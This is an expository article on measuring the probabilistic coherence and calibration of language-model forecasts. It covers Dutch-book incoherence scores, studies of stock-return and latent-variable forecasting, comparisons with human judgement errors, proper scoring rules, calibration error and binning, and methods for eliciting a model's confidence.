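L = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

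The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j, the minimum is the profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest worst-case profit the bettor can get by choosing the stakes. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet.

In one of their cases, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, in units of the stock's recent standard deviation. It gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor collects a third on one narrow ticket and pays out a third on the wide one. Otherwise,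 no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about 0.011 in every case.

The same number is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, which is the smallest t such that changing each probability by at most t can make the set coherent. In the example, the gap is 0.0334. To close it, one can raise the probability of each narrow range by a third of the gap, again about 0.011, and lower that of the wide range by the same amount.

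To see why the two numbers agree, take any coherent forecast q. Under its distribution, the bets average a profit of Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). The guaranteed profit can't exceed this average, which is at most the largest single difference between q and p because the stakes total at most 1. So the guaranteed profit is at most the distance from p to any coherent forecast, and the minimax theorem of game theory shows that it equals the distance to the nearest one.

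The score depends on which events the tester asks about. Without the question about the wide range, the forecast in the example would be coherent. Adding a question can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it. The number of tickets also affects the score. A gap of 0.0334 between an event and its complement would give a profit of 0.017, because the bettor splits the stake between two tickets instead of three. Comparing scores from different sets of events is therefore risky.

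### Fifteen models on a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a stock on one date between August and December 2025. The models saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. The researchers divided the next day's return into four ranges, with edges at −1, 0 and 1, combined these into 14 events, and asked each question about an event in a separate session. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for 345,500 of the study's 365,100 elicitations, including all the later experiments.

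GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with a mean profit of 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, with 0.199. On average, making Mistral's forecasts coherent would require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. A forecaster that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would give the bettor a profit of 0.25, because the bettor could sell a quarter of a ticket on each of the four ranges, take in 0.5 and pay out 0.25. Rounding doesn't explain even GPT-OSS-120B's small profit. Rounding answers to four decimal places can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, and the model's profit was at least twenty times that on 48 of the 100 stock-days.

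Accuracy varied much less than coherence. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures.

The Brier scores probably fall in a narrow range largely because of the task. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only how often each range occurs would score about 0.205 on these 14 events. Tomorrow's return is hard to predict better than that, so a good model can gain little advantage over the others. On questions where knowledge helps more, accuracy might vary as much as coherence does.

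The test doesn't require known outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to trading days two, five and ten years away, where GPT-OSS-120B's mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008. But the dogmatic forecaster described earlier, who is certain that every stock will rise 150 percent, would get a perfect score of zero, and so would an uninformative forecaster. Li and colleagues describe a system that always gives 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to each complement. Its answers reveal nothing about the case, but they satisfy every rule in the researchers' test.

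### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions were more closely related. Andrews and Sarkar showed it two stocks and added 16 questions about both, such as whether stock A will fall in the lowest range and stock B in the highest. The mean profit rose by 0.0024, more than doubling the model's original score.

Adding questions can only raise the score, so another comparison used sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about both. In a "linked" set, the four joint questions cover the cases where A lands in its lowest range and B lands in each of its four ranges, so their probabilities must add up to the probability that A lands in its lowest range. In a "dispersed" set, each joint question concerns a different range of A, so no such sum applies. The linked sets yielded 0.001 more profit than the dispersed sets, and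 0.002 more in a similar comparison across two trading days.

Andrews and Sarkar also tested remarks with no bearing on the stock. They inserted one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of the notes raised incoherence significantly, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The largest increases came from a note saying that the person's gut feeling was around 70 percent and from one expressing optimism. In the worst cases, incoherence rose roughly tenfold.

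A hint of 70 percent could have this effect by pulling every answer towards the same number. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event 0.3 and its complement 0.7, and the hint moves each answer a quarter of the way to 0.7. The answers become 0.4 and 0.7, which sum to 1.1. If the hint is a reason to think the event more likely, the model should also lower its probability for the complement.

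Relevant information had mixed effects. The model's probabilities were more coherent when the prompt stated how often past returns had fallen in each range. They were less coherent when the prompt told the model to count those returns itself and start from the result, perhaps because it counted differently in different sessions. A news headline about the company also made them less coherent.

Averaging the answers from repeated runs helped only modestly. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs in 95 percent of cases, so variation between runs accounts for little of its incoherence.

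### Asking about all the events at once

Incoherence almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt. The remaining profit was about as large as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but pairing events with a looser logical connection increased it.

Within one response, a model can calculate later answers from earlier ones. Once it has written 0.16, 0.34 and 0.33 for three of the four ranges, it can get the fourth by subtraction and the other ten events by addition. A reasoning model can do the same calculation in its chain of thought before it answers. The list will then be coherent even if the model had no settled view of the stock beforehand. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), answers from independent sessions test whether a single distribution can represent the model's responses,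 while answers from one chat test the weaker hypothesis that the model stays coherent within one context.

A model's stated numbers can agree better with one another while fitting the evidence less well. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave GPT-4o a few observations and had it fill in further values, either all in one response or one at a time, repeating each procedure 50 times. The values written in one response fitted one another better than those given one at a time, but fitted the original observations less well.

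Either a stable distribution or a model that calculates later probabilities from earlier ones in the list could explain Andrews and Sarkar's result. They shuffled the order of the 14 questions but scored each list separately. One could test between the explanations by combining some probabilities from one list with the rest from a list in another order. If the same distribution produced both lists, the combined set should be coherent too. If the model's first few numbers depend on the order and it calculates the rest from them, each list will be coherent but the combined set won't.

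Either way, GPT-OSS-120B can evidently apply the rules when it is shown the related events. Andrews and Sarkar propose training models to reason through related events before answering a single question. They tried the full list only on this model, so it's unclear how well the list would work for a model as incoherent as Mistral Small 3.2.

Some newer models do well even in separate sessions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models problems that depend on something unobserved. In one, newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from a newspaper's record whether it is careful or careless. The model states the probability of closure directly and, in other sessions, the parts from which one can calculate it:

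P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes given careful) + P(careless) × P(closes given careless)

With the correct values, this is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the recombined ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. In log-odds, Potash's main scale, the average gaps were 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.37 for the least coherent model, Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models were nearly perfect on artificial problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest when the evidence was given in words ("usually", "most sources are careful") and the claim had several parts that all had to be true.

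Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate instability from lasting incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. After subtracting the effect of rewording, the gap was 0.11 for GLM, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini. Longer reasoning made no clear difference. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and came third.

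### Comparison with human errors

People's probability judgements are incoherent in a regular way. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models err in the same way. They asked about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero. Two of them are

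Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

In experiments with people, expressions with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, like Z₁, average about zero. Expressions with one more added term than subtracted terms, like Z₃, are positive, and those with two more are about twice as high. All four models showed this pattern, although the larger ones deviated less.

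A psychological theory called the Bayesian Sampler explains the human pattern by supposing that people imagine a few cases, count how often the event happens in them, and then move their estimate towards one half because the sample is small. If the underlying probability is θ, the number of imagined cases N and the strength of the adjustment β, the average judgement is

N / (N + 2β) × θ + β / (N + 2β)

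With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.7 for "A or B". The judgements become 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, so Z₃ is 0.10. In Z₁ the extra 0.1 is added twice and subtracted twice, so it cancels. Checking the complement rule doesn't reveal this error either, because 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.26 and 0.74, which still add up to 1.

The resemblance to people doesn't prove that models produce their answers the same way. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, fits their data equally well. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because next-token prediction can be described as implicit Bayesian inference, but they present this link as a conjecture. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything also produces the pattern, in its most extreme form.

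Potash's results don't suggest that current models share one mechanism either. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were higher on average than its recombined ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's were lower. Most of the incoherence varied from problem to problem.

### Coherence as a stand-in for accuracy

Researchers can't score a forecast about 2028 until 2028, but they can measure a forecaster's coherence immediately. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined whether coherence predicts accuracy. They turned ten rules into checks and tested forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They used questions with known outcomes, 242 from prediction websites and 1,000 from news articles.

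The table shows how strongly violations of each rule correlated with the Brier score across forecasters, and how often the reasoning model o1-mini failed. The first figure in each cell is for the prediction websites and the second for the news questions.

| Check | Rule | Correlation | o1-mini failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Complement rule | 0.60 / −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Paraphrase | Equal probabilities for equivalent questions | 0.57 / 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
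| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 / 0.21 | 27% / 18% |
| AndOr | Addition rule | 0.20 / 0.02 | 65% / 57% |
| And | Conjunction rule | 0.68 / 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 / −0.24 | 48% / 48% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 / 0.63 | 60% / 63% |
| Cond | Conditional probability rule | 0.92 / 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
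| CondCond | The same rule for three events in a row | 0.78 / 0.75 | 30% / 54% |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | 0.20 / −0.11 | 47% / 45% |

These figures use what Paleka and colleagues call the arbitrage score. It is also a guaranteed profit, but here the prices move as the bettor trades, according to a logarithmic rule. If a model gives probability a to a statement and b to its negation, the score is

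V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 have a logarithmic score of 0.01, which is the threshold for failure. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives both pairs 0.05. The logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0 or 1 more heavily, which makes sense when the difference between a 1 percent and an 11 percent risk matters more than the difference between 50 and 60 percent.

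A second score, the frequentist one, allows for chance. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event happens. If it runs new simulations for each question, its probabilities will rarely fit together exactly. A set of answers fails if its discrepancy is larger than such a forecaster would produce about 99 percent of the time. For a statement and its negation, the score is approximately

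|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

and the threshold is 0.129. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail.

Averaged over all ten checks, the correlation with the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the score and the set of questions. Part of this correlation arises because better models do better at most things. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The conditional probability check correlated considerably more strongly. But I would not rely on any single row of the table, because the study had at most 15 forecasters, several of them built on the same models, and the correlation for negation even changed sign between the two sets of questions.

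Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them coherent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a model a question and one or more related questions. It then finds the coherent probabilities that a bettor would use to profit from inconsistencies in the model's answers, and returns the probability for the original question. If the model gives 0.7 to a question and 0.4 to a paraphrase, the program returns 0.555. With GPT-4o-mini, this made forecasts more coherent on the rule that the program used, and repeating the process increased coherence on that rule further. It didn't reliably make forecasts more accurate, or more coherent on other rules.

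Making a set of probabilities coherent can make an individual answer worse. Zhu and Griffiths cite earlier work by Leitgeb and Pettigrew showing that for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set closer to the truth, but this guarantee applies only to the set as a whole. For example, replacing both 0.7 and 0.4 with 0.555 improves the total score for the two questions whether or not the event happens. If it does happen, though, the answer to the original question gets worse, moving from 0.7 to 0.555, and the program returns only that answer. When a model answers the added questions less well than the original one, the correction can bring in their errors.

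Improving accuracy may do more for coherence than the reverse. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. They found fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, although they had not trained the model for coherence.

Incoherence is more useful as a warning that an answer may be wrong. Within each of the seven models Potash tested, larger gaps between direct and recombined answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. The recombined answer was more accurate in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model.

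### From probabilities to choices

Andrews extends the approach from a model's stated probabilities to its choices. In place of de Finetti's theorem, Andrews uses Afriat's theorem, a 1967 result in economics. Under Afriat's theorem, a utility function (a score for every basket of goods, with more goods scoring higher) can explain a set of purchases made at various prices and budgets if and only if the purchases never contradict one another in a certain way.

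Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and a model with a budget of 10 buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. The prices then swap, and the model spends the same budget on 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8. The first choice therefore implies that the model prefers the first basket, while the second implies that it prefers the second, so no utility function fits both choices.

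Andrews suggests measuring the size of such a contradiction with an index that counts a basket as a rejected alternative only if it costs no more than a fraction e of the budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear, up to a maximum of 1. In the example it is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80 percent of the budget. According to Andrews, Chen and colleagues found average values above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than those for people in comparable experiments. Their study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so testing a wider range of choices might reveal more contradictions.

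A model could pass both tests and still make choices that don't match its probabilities. A theorem by Echenique and Saito (2015) provides a test that covers beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay out if it rains and tickets that pay out if it stays dry, and it buys more of whichever kind costs twice as much as the other. If the model values each extra unit of money no more than the last, buying more rain tickets makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and buying more dry tickets makes sense only if rain is at most half as likely. No single belief about the weather can therefore explain both choices. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to a language model.

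Passing would show that some belief and some utility function explain the choices, but both could be terrible. Failing isn't always a fault, because the theorem's standard excludes ambiguity aversion (a preference for known risks over unknown ones), which Andrews notes some people might want in a system that faces real uncertainty. A tester who wants to allow ambiguity aversion would need a weaker standard, and economists have developed tests for several such standards.

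## How calibration is scored

Unlike incoherence, calibration can only be confirmed by marking the model's answers. Let C be the confidence a model states in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | C = p) = p, for every confidence p that it states

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states 90 percent confidence in 100 of its answers, and 70 of those are right. It states 60 percent confidence in the other 100, and 60 of those are right. The model is overconfident by 20 points at 90 percent and calibrated at 60 percent.

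### Calibration error

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy, accₖ, with its average confidence, confₖ. With nₖ answers in bin k and N in total,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

The root-mean-square version squares the gaps before averaging them:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (accₖ − confₖ)² )

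In the example, ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10, and the RMS error is √(½ × 0.04) = 0.141. The RMS error is higher because squaring gives large gaps more weight. If each group had a gap of 0.10, both measures would be 0.10.

Neither formula distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10 here. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in this signed gap. If 80 of the 60-percent answers had been right, the signed gap would be zero even though ECE would be 0.20.

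### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule gives each answer a penalty that depends on the stated confidence p and the outcome y. The rule is proper, in the definition that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use, if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper:

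Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

To see why, take an answer with probability q of being right. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A rule that used the absolute difference between p and y as the penalty would not be proper. If q is 0.7, honestly reporting p = 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting p = 1 would give only 0.30.

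The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99 percent confidence and infinite at 100 percent, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. A single wrong answer at 100 percent confidence therefore makes the logarithmic score for the whole test infinite, unless the tester caps confidences below 100 percent.

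The model in the example has a Brier score of 0.245 and a logarithmic score of 0.719. Saying "50 percent" every time would score 0.25 and 0.693, so the model does slightly better than that on the Brier score and worse on the logarithmic score. Strictly proper rules all favour honesty, but they can rank two flawed forecasters differently.

In 1973 Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. With acc as the overall accuracy,

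Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(confₖ − accₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(accₖ − acc)²

uncertainty = acc(1 − acc)

The reliability term is the square of the RMS calibration error, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across confidence groups around the overall average. Here the Brier score is 0.0200 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. This forecast does not meet that criterion, since its resolution (0.0025) is far below its reliability term (0.0200).

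Other strictly proper scores for yes-or-no outcomes also split into terms for reliability and resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended this result to forecasts with any finite number of outcomes. Murphy's formula is exact only when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, so if a bin mixes 81 and 89 percent, the three parts no longer add up exactly to the score.

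### Discrimination and the constant forecaster

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(C_right > C_wrong) + ½ P(C_right = C_wrong)

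The example has 130 right and 70 wrong answers, which make 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 70 × 40 = 2,800 pairs, and 4,500 pairs are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or 0.555, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The table compares the original model with three others: a forecaster that gives the same 200 answers but always assigns 65 percent confidence, a corrected model that assigns 70 percent wherever the original assigned 90, and a forecaster that always assigns 50 percent.

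| Stated confidence | ECE | RMS error | Brier | Logarithmic | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.245 | 0.719 | 0.555 |
| 70% or 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 | 0.555 |
| Always 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.5 |
| Always 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

The constant 65 percent forecaster has no calibration error and a better Brier score than the original model, although its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to trust. The corrected model also has a calibration error of zero, so that score alone doesn't distinguish the two. AUROC differs between them, but it is the same for the corrected model and the overconfident one because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Replacing the higher confidence with 2 percent and the lower with 1 percent would also give an AUROC of 0.555.

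Whether the original model or the constant forecaster is more useful depends on the decision. Suppose a user gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 2 by acting on a wrong one. Acting is then worthwhile on average only if the answer is more than 67 percent likely to be right. A user who relies on the original model acts on the 90-percent answers, gaining 70 from the right ones and losing 60 on the wrong ones, for a net gain of 10, while a user who relies on the constant forecaster never acts and gains nothing. If the user loses 4 on each wrong answer instead, acting on the overconfident model's answers results in a net loss of 50, and the constant forecaster's result is still zero.

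Because of cases like the first, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that testers should compare systems by proper scores alone. They would keep calibration measures for developers who want to find and repair a fault, as in the corrected row of the table. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want every benchmark to report a calibration score next to its main result. They found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families.

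Ferrer and Ramos are right about ranking systems, but they go too far in saying that calibration has no practical role when nobody can change the system. A user who knows that this model is right only 70 percent of the time when it states 90 percent confidence can correct for that without changing the model. The user couldn't work out that correction from a Brier score of 0.245.

### Why calibration error is not enough

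With limited data, a forecaster who states the true probabilities can get a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than one who always gives the same probability, though both can reach zero with unlimited data. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with n events whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. If n = 100 and every distinct confidence has its own bin, each of the honest forecaster's probabilities is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the expected ECE is about 0.33. A forecaster who always says 50 percent puts all 100 events into one bin, where chance largely averages out, and gets about 0.03. Using ten bins reduces the honest forecaster's error only to about 0.10. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, with 0.17 for the honest forecaster and 0.25 for the constant one.

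Lu and colleagues remove the incentive to misreport confidence by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin and weighting it by the square of the bin's share of the answers. An honest forecaster then scores at least as well on average as a dishonest one. But a forecaster who knows the average accuracy and always reports it can still tie with an honest forecaster whose confidence varies, so the measure still doesn't reward discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

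The Brier score also needs care when a model rates its own answers, because its uncertainty term then depends on how often the model is right. In weather forecasting, that term describes the weather, which no forecaster can change. A model with 95 percent accuracy that always states 95 percent would have a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than any row of the table, despite having no discrimination. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the model with the lowest Brier score the best calibrated, but a low score may come mostly from accuracy. Ferrer and Ramos recommend normalising proper scores, and one way is to divide by the score of the best constant forecaster. A result above 1 is then worse than that constant forecast. The original model gets 0.245 / 0.2275 = 1.08, and the 95 percent model gets exactly 1.

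The Brier score can also reward a model for choosing a worse answer. Suppose a model can choose between an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right and one with a 10 percent chance, and it reports that chance as its confidence. The expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the worse answer gets the better score. Lu and colleagues found this problem in squared calibration errors and fixed it by adding a term for wrong answers. Adding the error rate to the Brier score works the same way. The expected totals become 0.75 and 0.99, so the better answer gets the lower penalty.

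### Bins and sample size

The number of bins can greatly change the result. With all 200 answers of the example in one bin, both calibration errors are 0.10. With one bin per answer, the ECE is 0.41 and the RMS error is 0.495, which is the square root of the Brier score. Wide bins let overconfidence in some answers cancel underconfidence in others, while narrow bins count chance as miscalibration, and any number of bins between these extremes has both problems to some degree.

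Researchers have no common convention for binning predictions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use twenty. *AugMix* (2019) puts 100 predictions into each bin, whatever range of confidence they cover. When Lu and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier, the more accurate versions scored better on the conventional calibration error with one number of bins, and the less accurate ones scored better with another. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, and the plots differed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins.

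Two methods use the data to set the bins, so the tester doesn't have to choose them. Dimitriadis and colleagues merge neighbouring groups of forecasts whenever the group with higher confidence is right less often. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues increase the number of bins, each holding the same number of forecasts, as long as accuracy rises with confidence from bin to bin. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies the second method to language models.

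No binning method makes up for a small sample. Roelofs and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated classifiers and found that the standard measure, with 15 equal-width bins, gave large errors on samples of 200. In a second simulation, with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, detecting a miscalibration of 2 percent required more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 percent were reliably detectable. A model that uses few distinct confidences is easier to test. In the example, 100 answers share the value 90 percent. A model calibrated at that value would rarely get fewer than 84 or more than 96 of them right, so chance does not explain a count of 70.

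Asking the same 200 questions three times, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did, shows how much the score varies between repeats, but not how much it would change with 200 other questions.

### Which questions and which answers count

Matta and colleagues stress that calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. They prove this by considering only the questions a model got wrong, on which any confidence above zero is too high. Nobody could pick out those questions in advance, but ordinary differences in difficulty also change calibration. Suppose a model always states 80 percent confidence and is right on 95 percent of easy questions and 65 percent of hard ones. It is calibrated on an equal mixture of the two, but underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 points on the hard ones.

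Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured this with a task whose difficulty they could adjust. They told 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked for a guess at the age of death and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supplied the true probabilities. The models' average stated probability was 34.2 percent for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6 percent, and 80.5 percent for the twenty-year range, where the true figure was 92.0 percent. A test with 32 one-year questions for every 68 twenty-year questions would therefore show no overconfidence on average. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy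 does.

Adding questions that nobody could answer can improve every score except accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* deliberately includes some, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. If we add 100 four-option questions of this kind to the example, and the model guesses, states 25 percent confidence on each and gets 25 right, its scores improve even though it handles the original 200 questions exactly as before. ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.067, the Brier score falls from 0.245 to 0.226, and AUROC rises from 0.555 to 0.70.

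Refusals raise the same problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random answer at 25 percent confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. If the model in the example had refused the 100 extra questions, this rule would on average give it the improved scores just described, while leaving the refusals out would give it the original, worse ones. Leaving refusals out gives a better Brier score than this rule only if the model scores below 0.1875 on the questions it answers, which is the expected score of a random guess at 25 percent confidence. Counting a refusal as a wrong answer with zero confidence would be even more generous, because the Brier penalty would be zero.

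Michael and colleagues dropped 54 hedged replies, such as "maybe", and any replies their program couldn't read. They then kept only the questions that every model had answered, which left 86 of the 230 logic questions from a law school admission test. A hedged or unreadable reply from one model therefore removed that question for the other ten. A calibration score is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many answers are missing and why.

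### Calibrated but incoherent, coherent but miscalibrated

Even on a large and well-chosen set of questions, calibrated probabilities can be incoherent, as in Kato's example of an event and its negation. This can also happen when one statement implies another. Suppose a model judges where 100 people were born. It gives "born in Paris" a probability of 0.9 for 50 of them, and 45 were born there. It gives 0.3 for the other 50, and 15 were born there. It gives "born in France" a probability of 0.8 for all 100, and 80 were born there. All these probabilities are calibrated. Yet the model rates the first 50 people as more likely to be born in Paris than in France, which is impossible. A bettor could make a Dutch book against it by selling it a Paris ticket for 0.9 and buying a France ticket from it for 0.8.

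Conversely, the model with the 200 answers can be coherent but poorly calibrated. If it gives a 90 percent chance that an answer is right and a 10 percent chance that the same answer is wrong, the two probabilities add up to 1, so no Dutch book is possible. But its answers are right only 70 percent of the time.

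## How a model's confidence is obtained, and how well calibrated it is

Calculating a calibration score requires a confidence for every answer, which a language model doesn't automatically supply. Testers obtain it by reading the probabilities of certain tokens, asking the model for a number, or asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. These three methods can give very different calibration errors for the same model on the same questions.

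### Three ways to get a number

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced the standard way of using token probabilities in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The tester shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and calculates

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

One way to obtain a model's confidence is to ask it whether its answer is true or false and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. If "True" has probability 0.72 and "False" has 0.08, with other words sharing the rest, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. This takes one short extra request per answer. It depends on the model's ability to judge its own answers and requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

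A variant uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.81 and 1 gets 0.90. This works badly after a chain of thought because, as Michael and colleagues point out, once the reasoning has named option C as the answer, the token "C" becomes very probable, however doubtful the reasoning was.

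Verbal confidence is a probability that the model writes in its output. Lin, Hilton and Evans explored it in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the verbal confidence of models trained on human feedback can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. The method uses a few extra tokens and works with any model. It assumes that the model can estimate how reliable its answer is and express that estimate as a percentage. Models tend to round their percentages, as people do. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan task, 91 percent of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of five.

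Sampling-based confidence measures how often a model gives the same answer, rather than asking the model to judge itself. Matta and colleagues use a version named SliCK. They ask each question 16 times at temperature 0.5, have a language model group the answers by meaning, and drop refusals. An answer's confidence is the share of the remaining answers that fall in its group. If the model answers 1980 twelve times, answers 1981 three times and refuses once, 1980 gets 12/15, or 0.80. Each question requires 16 full answers and 16 requests to the grouping model, which may split one answer into two groups or merge different answers.

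Measuring confidence by sampling relies on the strong assumption that a model gives each answer in proportion to the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. A lower temperature makes the most probable answer more frequent, so the measured confidence depends on a setting unrelated to the model's knowledge. A model optimized to be right as often as possible also shouldn't vary its answers. If 1980 has a 60 percent chance of being correct and 1981 a 40 percent chance, the model does best by always answering 1980, and its measured confidence will then be 100 percent. Dropping refusals distorts the result further, because a model that refuses 15 times and guesses once also gets a confidence of 100 percent.

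### How much the choice matters

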